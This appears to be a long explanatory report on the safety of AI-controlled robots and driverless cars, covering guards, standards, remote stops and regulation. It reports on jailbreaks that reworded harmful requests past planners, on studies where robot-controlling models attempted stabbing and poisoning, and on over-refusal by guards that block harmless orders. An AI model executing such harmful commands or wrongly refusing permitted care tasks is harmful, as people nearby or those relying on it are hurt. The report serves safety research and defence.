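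A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the movements itself, using camera images and an instruction to calculate where the arm should go next. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao et al., 2026) describes VLAs that output seven numbers at each step: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for whether it is open or closed. On a real arm, one of these models repeated the calculation twice a second until it finished the task or ran out of time. VLAs learn largely by imitating recorded demonstrations.

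Newer systems combine the two designs. In Google DeepMind's system, a reasoning model called ER 2 talks to the user, plans the task and directs a VLA that controls the motors (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). General-purpose language models can also work at a lower level. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several such models control of simulated and real robots in a range of ways, including direct motor commands.

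These designs differ in where a refusal can happen. A planner can refuse in words, and a reasoning model can decline to pass on a step. Many VLAs output only movements and cannot express a refusal, so something outside them has to refuse.

### Why refusing harmful text is not enough

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for harmful text, but researchers showed in 2024 that people could talk even commercial robots into harmful acts.

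One difficulty is that the harm often depends on who is nearby. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A robot can also cause harm without using force on anyone. Moving a wheelchair across a room is ordinary tidying unless its owner is in bed and needs it to get out.

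A dangerous task can also consist of steps that are each harmless. Filling a kettle, carrying it and tilting it are all normal kitchen work. A check applied to one step at a time may approve all of them, and a check at the start of the task may be out of date by the end. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that even a single action can immediately change the risk.

Chen and colleagues measured how well VLAs handle context using pairs of tasks that needed nearly the same motion, one safe and one hazardous, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They trained four VLAs only on the safe tasks. As the models got better at those, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. In tests on a real arm, which used a soft mannequin and harmless stand-ins for dangerous objects, one model completed 46% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. In the handover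 task, the figures were 89% and 82%.

Stating a harmful purpose made little or no difference to whether the models completed a task. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave two vision-language-action models (VLAs) ordinary tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as turning on a stove, and added either a harmless or a harmful reason. One of the models, π0.5, completed 97% of the tasks with a harmless reason and 95% to 97% of those with a harmful one.

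The second VLA completed none of its 560 runs with an added reason, even when the reason was harmless, because it couldn't cope with the longer instruction. A buyer could easily mistake this incompetence for safety. Testers can prevent this mistake by measuring how often the robot completes a matching safe task and how far it gets with the hazardous one before it fails. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated hazardous tasks, one model finished slightly less often than another (34% against 36%) but reached the point just before harm much more often (62% against 46%).

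### Checking a plan with RoboGuard

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, is a checking system for robots that use a language model as a planner. It works in four steps:

1. Before the robot goes into use, its designer writes a few general rules and describes what the robot can do. The tests used three rules, which were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas.
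2. The robot builds a map of the places, objects and people around it, and updates the map as it moves.
3. A separate language model turns the general rules into specific ones for that map. This model never receives the user's words, so the user can't talk it into an exception.
4. A conventional program checks the proposed plan against the specific rules. If the plan breaks any of them, the program replaces it with one that doesn't.

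The specific rules are formulas in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about what happens over time. RoboGuard joins them into one:

φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Here each φᵢ is one specific rule, and ∧ means "and", so a plan has to satisfy every rule. Suppose someone is standing in a narrow passage, which the map calls region 2. One rule might then be:

φ₁ = G ¬goto(region 2)

G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to region 2. If the planner proposes going to region 1 and then region 2, the program checks the steps in order, finds that the second breaks the rule, and rejects the plan. Because the program checks the whole sequence, it can catch a plan whose steps would each look harmless alone.

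Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final check can't approve a plan that breaks the specific rules. The proof doesn't show that those rules are right, and RoboGuard's failures come from errors in the rules. In some tests, for example, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

The table gives the main results from simulation. The figures for harmful requests are the share that produced a harmful plan.

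| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful request, stated plainly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful request, reworded to get past the planner's refusals | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| The same, by an attacker who can see RoboGuard's internal workings | Not tested | 5.2% |

The planner's own training was enough to stop most plain requests but very few of the reworded ones. RoboGuard stopped nearly all of both.

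The researchers also tested RoboGuard on a small wheeled robot. All 35 of the reworded harmful requests worked without RoboGuard, and none worked with it. With only 35 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. In one trial, the robot was asked to collide with a person when its map showed nobody. RoboGuard let the robot explore, then blocked the approach once a person appeared on the map.

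The separate language model has to reason step by step before it writes the rules. Without this reasoning, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. If false sensor readings hide a person, it may not write a rule to protect them. Evidence on wrongful refusals is also limited because the researchers tested only ten kinds of safe task. RoboGuard checks plans made of named functions, so it can't be applied directly to a VLA that outputs only gripper positions.

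### Guards and training for vision-language-action models

The simplest protection for a VLA is a text guard, a second AI model that reads each instruction and blocks harmful ones. Karne and Balaji tested three widely available guards on instructions that stated the same harmful purpose with varying openness. They also had people judge a sample.

| How the instruction stated its purpose | Flagged by the guards | Judged harmful by people |
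|---|---|---|
| Harmless purpose | 0% | 10% |
| Harm implied | 0–6% | 82% |
| Harm stated as a fact | 0–33% | 96% |
| Harm announced bluntly | 92–98% | 100% |

People recognised most of the implied harms, so the harms were not too ambiguous to detect. Karne and Balaji think the guards fail because developers built them for chatbots, where harmful requests usually state their goal. The study covers only five tasks in one simulated kitchen, but its results give no reason to trust a chatbot's guard on a robot.

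Reading the VLA's internal activity could in principle catch what a text guard misses. A simple test of this activity separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly in the language models from which the two VLAs were built, but less well after robot training. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the score for implied harm fell by 0.27 in one model family and by 0.20 in the other. The VLAs may still encode the difference in a form the test couldn't detect.

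A guard has more information if it checks the scene as well as the instruction. Chen and colleagues used a separate vision-language model to assess both and hold the robot's arm still if it predicted a hazard. The model detected 93% of the hazards to people and every electrical and fire hazard, but only 73% of the chemical ones. It missed all the threats to property, such as throwing away a valuable object.

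They also tried training the VLA itself to refuse. For every demonstration of a safe task, they added one in which the arm received a hazardous instruction, began to move and then returned to its resting position. On the real arm, this reduced the completion rate for hazardous tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%, or two in 500 trials. The rate for safe tasks hardly changed, at 47.4%.

This is the strongest published result for a VLA, but the refusal examples used in training came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so it doesn't show how the arm would respond to an unfamiliar kind of hazard. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were in pairs where the safe and hazardous versions looked alike. A maker could combine this training with a judge that looks at the scene, which may catch hazards the training didn't cover.

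### What Google DeepMind's benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind has published a series of robot-safety tests named after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey three laws. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which was built from hospital injury reports and altered photographs of everyday scenes. The model being tested receives a situation in text or images and must classify an instruction as undesirable or not. In one example, a recycling robot is told to ignore a nearby child and keep crushing rubbish.

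They also gave the models "constitutions", lists of rules in plain language. With the best list, a model agreed with the benchmark's answers 84.3% of the time. A program that automatically revised the rules raised one list's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. Written rules are also practical because a hospital or city can read them and adapt them to its own circumstances. But even with the best list, the model got about one answer in six wrong, and a model that answers correctly may still direct a robot badly.

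*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which adds questions about the limits of a particular robot's body and about videos in which someone is about to get hurt. For the videos, the model has to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, the models did worse with video than with text, and none reasoned adequately about a specific robot's limits. Small models that run on the robot itself scored lower than large ones in data centres, which is a safety concern because a robot that loses its connection has only the smaller model.

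A third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports, in the model card for ER 2, that the model complies with Google's policies on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does. This is a different kind of result, because those policies cover the content a model generates and not a robot's physical actions.

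Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also reports that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' detection of people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A buyer should use this detection in addition to a certified safety function, not in place of one.

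The most recent benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, measures how well a robot's model resists users who try to persuade it to break its rules. Google released it on 10 November 2026, the same day Parada (2026) announced the company's newest robot system in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, scored 99.5%.

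That is a high score, but a determined user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher. Either way, the operator should set the robot to stop accepting orders from an account after several refusals and to alert a person.

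### Openly harmful commands

Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, examined how language models would direct robots in everyday situations, such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home. They also tested harmful tasks, which they based on research and on FBI reports about people who use technology to stalk or abuse others. Every model they tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*.

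The models in the study gave answers and did not move real robots, and a single bad approval was enough for a model to fail. That standard is strict, but it is sensible for a machine that works beside a frail person. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the researchers want independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In September 2026 the organisation Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three AI systems controlled real two-armed robots. Two were recent general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the third was MolmoAct2. The researchers asked for five openly hazardous acts, including stabbing a baby doll. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. If the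 trials were evenly divided among models and tasks, that model refused that task every time.

The 97% in the title of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, can't be a share of all 300 trials unless a model sometimes refused a task and attempted it anyway. There were 22 refusals, so at most 278 trials, or 93%, were attempts without a refusal. Both figures are alarming, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

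It is harder to explain why these models refused so little when the older planner in the RoboGuard tests refused nearly all plain requests. The planner may have refused more because it worked with words and named functions, which resemble the conversations in which developers teach models to refuse. Working out how to move an arm may be much less like that training. Testing the same model with the same requests in both roles would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done so. Until someone does, a good refusal rate in conversation is weak evidence of how the same model will behave when it controls a robot.

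### Missed harms and wrongful refusals

A guard can catch more harmful orders if it is allowed to refuse more harmless ones. Karne and Balaji adjusted their text guards to suit robot instructions. When the guards wrongly flagged 1% to 3% of harmless instructions, 50% to 90% of the runs with an implied harm still went ahead. Most of the guards got that share below 50% only when they wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless instructions.

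The guard that looked at the scene also missed 7% of the hazards to people and wrongly blocked 22% of the matching safe tasks. Suppose a home robot receives 100 orders a day and one order in 10,000 is harmful. At those rates, it would wrongly refuse about 22 orders a day, and only about one refusal in 2,400 would be justified. Wrongful refusals should be less common in practice, because Chen and colleagues chose safe tasks that closely resembled hazardous ones. But an owner who gets even a few every day will look for a way to switch the guard off.

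A robot's wrongful refusal can also hurt people directly, which a chatbot's unhelpful answer seldom does. For example, a care robot might refuse to bring someone their medicine or help them up after a fall.

A maker can set the balance by comparing the costs. If p is the probability that an order is harmful, H is the cost of carrying out a harmful order and C is the cost of refusing a harmless one, refusing is better when:

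pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + H)

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the robot should refuse when the probability of harm is above 1%, but if it would be only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. The robot therefore needs a lower threshold for moving a pan of boiling water than for moving a cushion, and a single setting will be wrong for one of them.

Besides obeying or refusing, the robot can move more slowly, wait until people have left, or put an object on a table instead of handing it over. It can also ask the user to confirm an odd request, which helps prevent mistakes but not deliberate harm, because a user who means harm will confirm it. For the most dangerous actions, the confirmation should come from somebody else, such as a nurse or a site supervisor.

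Limits on force and speed make this choice easier. If the robot can't hit anyone hard, its maker can make the guard fairly permissive about ordinary movements and strict about harms that don't depend on force, such as burns, electric shocks and poisoning. Chen and colleagues' judge caught every electrical hazard, with 5% false alarms, but it missed more than a quarter of chemical hazards. Keeping chemicals in a locked cupboard would be more reliable than using the judge.

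### Speed, distance and force

Industrial robots have long had protections that don't require the robot to understand anything. A separate computer, called a safety controller, monitors the arm's speed and position, and often the signal from a scanner that detects people. If the robot exceeds a limit, the controller slows or stops the motors. The AI model can't raise these limits, whatever movement it commands.

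"Safety-rated" means that engineers have shown how reliable such a function is. A common requirement is Performance Level d, which allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. No refusal method has a comparable figure. But Performance Level d covers only random faults, so the maker still has to protect the controller from intruders.

The international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose two parts cover the robot and the complete installation. ISO published new editions of both in 2025. ANSI, the American standards institute, says the changes include clearer requirements for safety functions and new ones for cybersecurity. According to IDEC, which makes industrial controls, the standard now divides robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, so that the protection matches the danger.

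One method is to keep the robot and people apart. The controller calculates a protective separation distance and stops the robot if anyone comes closer. In simplified form, the distance is:

S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + b + c

Here vₕ is the person's speed toward the robot, vᵣ is the robot's speed toward the person, tᵣ is the system's reaction time, tₛ is the robot's stopping time, b is the distance the robot covers while stopping, and c is an allowance for measurement errors and outstretched arms.

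Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves at 1 m/s. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot then stops in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres, an allowance of 0.2 metres gives S = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres. If a large AI model did the detecting and took half a second longer, the person and robot would close another 1.3 metres, doubling S to 2.6 metres. A fast, simple controller is therefore better for this job than a slower model that can interpret the scene.

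A robot that has to hand someone a cup can't stay separated from people, so for close work the standard limits the force and pressure of contact. The machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged parts and force limits for broad or padded ones. A force of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of padding produces a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same force on one square millimetre of a sharp edge produces 1,000 times as much pressure.

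IDEC points out that only a complete application can now be approved as "collaborative", meaning suitable for work alongside people. The application includes the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the robot arm. An arm that is safe with a soft gripper may be dangerous with a blade, so buyers shouldn't accept a claim that the arm alone is safe around people.

This also leaves a weakness against directed harm, because an authorised user can change the tool after the assessment. A maker could reduce this risk with a controller that recognises approved tools and allows only very slow movement with any other. This wouldn't help if the user put a dangerous object in an approved gripper. General-purpose robots can hardly avoid handling such objects, since kitchens and workshops are full of them.

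ISO 10218 also covers only workplaces. Its second part excludes installations that the public or non-working adults can enter (ISO, 2025). The maker of a robot for shops, streets or homes therefore can't rely on the standard, but can borrow its methods. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

### What the energy of a walking robot leaves out

A 60 kg humanoid walking at 1.5 m/s has a kinetic energy of:

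E = ½mv² = ½ × 60 × 1.5² = 67.5 joules, or about 68 J

If the robot bumps into a 75 kg person who is free to move, only about 37 of the 68 joules go into the contact, because the person moves with the push and carries away some of the energy. If the person is against a wall, all 68 joules can go into the contact.

But walking speed is a poor guide to what such a robot can do. The table compares walking with an arm movement and a fall, using round figures for the last two.

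| Movement | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole robot walking at 1.5 m/s | ½ × 60 × 1.5² | 68 J |
| A 3 kg forearm and hand moving at 6 m/s | ½ × 3 × 6² | 54 J |
| Whole robot falling, with its centre of mass dropping 0.8 m | 60 × 9.8 × 0.8 | 470 J |

One fast-moving arm can carry nearly as much energy as the whole robot does when walking, so limiting only walking speed leaves an important danger unaddressed. A fall releases about seven times as much energy, though only part of it would reach a person underneath.

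Kinetic energy also doesn't measure steady pushing. A robot that traps someone against a wall may be almost stationary, but its motors can keep pressing. A sharp or hot tool can also injure someone at an energy that would be harmless from a padded hand, which is one argument for banning armed robots.

A maker should set separate limits for walking speed, the speed of each limb, contact force and the tools the robot may hold. But a robot that can't push hard may be unable to lift a patient or open a heavy door, and a slow one may not be worth buying. To reduce these problems, the controller can allow more speed and force when nobody is within the separation distance, provided the system that detects people is safety-rated.

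### The missing standard for robots that balance

Cutting a robot's power is the usual response to danger, but it can make a two-legged robot fall on someone, because the robot has to keep moving its joints to stay on its feet. A fixed arm stays upright without power. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found in a study of humanoids that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when still.

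According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the existing standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. Companies were already using balancing robots when the new standard was proposed.

Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. It should therefore be ready around mid-2028. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when members can still change it substantially. ISO describes it as covering legged, wheeled and other self-balancing robots in industrial environments, so it won't apply to a humanoid in someone's home.

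Until then, a buyer can ask for the evidence that certification to a standard for balancing robots would require, though not for the certificate itself. The maker should be able to say how far the robot can fall in any direction, so that the site can keep people out of that area. A robot 1.7 metres tall that topples without stepping can reach about 1.7 metres from its feet, and further if it is moving or has its arms raised. Marking out that much space is easy in a warehouse but usually impossible in a small kitchen or hospital room, so it makes sense to start there with a lighter robot, or one on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power.

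## Stopping a vehicle or robot already under way

When built-in limits and refusals fail, someone has to stop a machine already in motion. The table lists the response steps in order, with times that are suggested targets, not legal limits.

| Step | Who can do it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Notice abnormal behaviour | The vehicle's own monitoring, passengers, bystanders, operator's staff | Under a second for the vehicle, longer for people |
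| Confirm it | Operator's staff | Within a minute, while the vehicle slows down |
| Stop the machine | Independent safety layer, passenger, operator | Immediately for the safety layer, seconds for people |
| Protect people nearby | Police, site staff | Within minutes |
| Halt similar machines if they may share the cause | Operator, regulator | Within minutes |
| Preserve records | Operator | Before anyone restarts or updates the machine |

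A remote stop can prevent later injuries, but only onboard protection can act soon enough to save the people directly ahead. The Magdeburg attack lasted just over a minute. California gives an operator 30 seconds to answer a call from the police, and a car at 40 km/h covers about 330 metres in that time.

A vehicle should start slowing before anyone has confirmed the danger, because slowing down for a false alarm does little harm. Staff can confirm the danger by comparing the vehicle's movements with its assigned trip and the commands it received. A car that leaves its route may be taking a detour, but acceleration on a command no employee sent is strong evidence of hijacking. After the vehicle stops, people should keep clear of its path until staff or police have made sure it can't move again.

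The operator should halt other machines if the cause could affect them too, as a stolen key or a faulty update could. A worn brake on one car would not justify halting the others.

California requires driverless cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and companies must keep the data for three years. The rule would not cover a car that someone stopped before it hit anyone, and sensor data may not show who sent a command. Operators should also save the trip request, the record of remote commands and the software version.

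### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car that can't or shouldn't continue its trip is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* define as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might pull into a parking space or onto the shoulder, or stop in its lane if there is no better option. The department's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to explain how a failing car would come to a controlled stop and, where feasible, move a safe distance from traffic.

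The driving software can begin this process itself, or a remote assistant can prompt it to do so. A passenger can also ask the car to pull over, but an intruder who controls the driving software could block the request. A separate button connected to the independent safety layer would still work, though a frightened or drunk passenger could use it to stop the car on a level crossing. As a compromise, the button could slow the car immediately and stop it only if the passenger keeps pressing.

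A stationary car can still be dangerous. California calls it a "vehicle immobilization" when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve or drive it. Companies testing driverless cars must report these stops monthly, including how long each one lasted, whether the car was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck within 50 metres of one another.

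### Police hotlines and emergency no-go orders

Since 1 July 2026, a California statute has set time limits for companies whose cars run without a human operator aboard. The table summarises the statute's text as published by FindLaw.

| Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Answer the emergency hotline | 30 seconds |
| Connect an official who uses the car's voice device to remote staff | 30 seconds |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area after an emergency no-go order | 2 minutes |
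| Give officials the information they need to start sending such orders | 30 business days |

Police officers, firefighters and dispatchers can order cars to stay out of an area by issuing what the statute calls an "emergency geofencing message". The message specifies the area, for example by address or coordinates, and how long cars must stay away.

None of these limits covers how soon a car must stop or leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department revised its definition of a no-go area after commenters objected that the draft went further than the statute. A company must now direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is stricter. It says that cars inside the area must leave, that others may not enter, and that a company's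 permit could be restricted or suspended for violations. Police should still plan for stray cars, since a car at 40 km/h can travel 1.3 kilometres in two minutes.

Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or move it themselves as an official directs. The word "or" leaves it unclear whether a company needs all three abilities. A city should ask for all three, since a stopped car can still be in the way. Heavy goods trucks are subject to the statute's hotline requirement but exempt from its requirements for a voice device and for police access to override controls.

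### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, six months before these limits took effect, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. During the outage, a hotline failed badly under heavy call volume.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks.

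The number of assistants needed to keep up with requests is roughly the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area. If each car sent a request once every five hours and each request took a minute, three assistants could keep up. If each car sent one every half hour, the company would need 28.

The filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually continued without anyone having to retrieve it. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

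Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls averaged five minutes, most of it on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. At a fire in Chinatown, the city sent its first message to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m., and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold about a car blocking the street. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text from the mayor to Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine.

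SFMTA says it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. But the hold times show that the hotline could not handle the emergency. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back in waves. It has since given the cars more information about power cuts, trained hotline staff further and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings argued that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

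Orders to stop a dangerous car should have their own staff and communication channel so that they never wait behind routine questions. SFMTA wants companies to test their emergency plans with public agencies. A useful exercise would simulate a surge of requests and measure how long the hotline takes to answer and how long a car takes to stop.

### Emergency crews and steering wheels

Complaints about driverless cars continued in 2026. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) told developers it had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes were not rare "edge cases". Carrier Management (2026) notes that the letter named no companies or specific incidents. The letter also gave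 no rate, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

*NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that first-responder leaders told regulators that driverless fleets, particularly Waymo's, seemed to be "backsliding". NHTSA asked to meet developers by the end of July. It has also started work on performance standards and new safety guidance, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*.

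Firefighters sometimes have to move a stuck car themselves. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, so they would have to use its touchscreen. Austin's fire chief, Matthew McElearney, wants federal regulators to require steering wheels in driverless cars. Wilkins (2026), in *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*, reports McElearney's concern that the touchscreen needs power, limits the car's speed and takes some skill to use. It could also be hard to use with gloves on or when the car is damaged.

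But a steering wheel could also let a passenger take over and drive into people. Touchscreen controls carry a similar risk, and Wilkins links to a report that a glitch gave Cybercab passengers access to such controls. McElearney's practical concerns are sound, but a maker could address them without a steering wheel by providing a simple physical control with backup power. It would work only at walking pace, keep collision avoidance on and stay locked until the operator has confirmed who is asking to use it. Firefighters wearing gloves should test it before the car enters service.

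### When the remote stop is the target

The main objection to remote stops is that an intruder could use them too, as the laid-off dealership worker in Austin did. An intruder who stopped a driverless fleet could strand passengers in dangerous places and block emergency vehicles. The power cut gave some idea of the disruption. Some stalled robotaxis blocked one another, according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre.

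It is better to keep the remote stop and limit the harm someone could do by misusing it than to remove it. Removing it would avoid this risk, but the operator would then have to chase a hijacked car. Like a backup collision-avoidance system, the channel that carries the stop command should be able to slow or stop the car but never steer or accelerate it.

The command should also act in stages.

| Stage | When to use it | Approval for one car | Approval for the whole fleet |
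|---|---|---|---|
| Accept no new trips | The operator suspects a fault | One person | One person |
| Slow down | Someone may have gained control | One person | One person |
| Pull over | The car should stop, and its driving software still works properly | One person | Two people |
| Brake in the lane | The car is about to hurt someone, or its driving software may be compromised | One person | Two people |

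The speed cap could be 20 km/h on a city street but would have to be higher on a freeway, because a car moving much more slowly than traffic could cause a crash.

Pulling over is normally safer than stopping in the lane, but it relies on the driving software to steer. If an intruder may control that software, the independent safety layer should brake immediately, even though this leaves the car in traffic.

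One person is enough to stop a single car, but stopping the whole fleet needs a second person's approval because stopping thousands of cars at once could endanger many people. Waiting for that approval is less dangerous if the first person can slow the whole fleet in the meantime. The operator can then stop cars area by area, starting with those most likely to be affected and keeping routes open for emergency vehicles. Restarting the cars should also need two people's approval, because they could then hurt someone again.

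Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that regulators should know what a remote worker can authorise, how the company logs each authorisation and how quickly it can withdraw that power. These are good questions to ask about stop commands too.

An intruder might instead block the command to stop. A car could guard against this by contacting the operator regularly and pulling over if it gets no reply for a set time. But if that time is short, a mobile network failure during a disaster could stop the whole fleet. California requires driverless cars to have a redundant communications network, and makers must explain what the car does if it loses the connection. If its sensors and software are working normally, the car could continue to a suitable parking place before stopping.

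Regulators can also halt a fleet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles normally gives 15 days' notice before it suspends a testing permit, but it must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It can also restrict the fleet's size, area or hours, which may be enough if the problem occurs only in certain conditions.

### Police power and privacy

California's statute lets officials send no-go orders by any commonly available means of communication, but it doesn't specify how a company should check who sent one. Companies and police forces should agree on a method in advance, since a false order could cut off transport to an area.

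The statute also sets no maximum length for a no-go order. Officials must base the initial duration on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, but they can extend it. An order meant to keep cars away from a dangerous crowd could make it harder for people to reach or leave a lawful protest. Publishing how many orders are issued, how long they last and the general reasons for them would help the public notice misuse.

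It is also unclear when police may stop an occupied car to detain the passenger. The statute does not cover warrants or what staff should tell the people inside. At a minimum, a remote stop should never lock passengers in.

Companies must continuously monitor the status of every car, which helps them notice hijacking but also creates records of people's movements. Companies testing cars in California must tell passengers from outside the company what personal information they may collect and how they will use it. This requirement does not settle how long a company should keep video from inside the car, or when police should be able to see it. An operator could save records from a serious incident and delete most other cabin video after a short, published period.

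### Stopping a robot without making it fall

Engineers divide machine stops into three categories, defined in the international standard IEC 60204-1.

| Category | What happens | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | The machine may drop a load or fall |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then loses power | It keeps moving for a moment |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | A fault or intruder could make it move again |

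An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a short pause, such as when someone walks past.

A category 0 stop suits a fixed arm with brakes, but a humanoid may fall before anyone can get clear. If its body drops 0.8 metres in free fall, the time is:

t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 0.8 / 9.8) ≈ 0.4 seconds

Here h is the height of the drop in metres and g is gravitational acceleration in m/s². A robot that topples stiffly would take longer. Even a person who reacts instantly and walks at 1.6 m/s covers only about 0.65 metres in 0.4 seconds, which may not be enough to escape a falling robot 1.7 metres tall.

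A category 1 stop is usually better for a humanoid because the robot can put down its load, kneel or sit, and then switch off its motors. But the robot needs its balance software to do this, and an intruder may control that software. So a separate safety controller should monitor the stop and cut the power if an arm speeds up or the robot moves toward someone. The robot may then fall, but this could be less dangerous than letting it continue an attack.

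Cutting power can also leave someone trapped. Many robot arms have brakes that lock when the power goes off, so an arm that has pinned a person against a wall may stay there. Staff need to know how to release the brakes by hand and support the arm while they do it.

Before a humanoid robot starts work, its maker should test the emergency stop with nobody nearby, while the robot is standing, walking and carrying a load. The buyer should ask how long each stop took and whether the robot fell.

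## What the law requires and how compliance is judged

A maker's duty to prove that its machines are protected depends on where it sells them. The European Union, Japan and many other places use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle's design before the maker can sell the vehicle. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA sets the safety standards and investigates when a vehicle appears not to meet them.

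Type approval gives the authority leverage, because the maker can't sell the product until it supplies the evidence. But it takes time, depends on the authority's expertise, and can miss deliberate cheating. Emissions regulators in Europe and the United States had approved Volkswagen's diesel cars before independent road tests helped expose their cheating software in 2015. Self-certification gets new designs onto the road sooner, but the regulator may not see the evidence until the public is already at risk.

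### The Cybercab and the Zoox robotaxi

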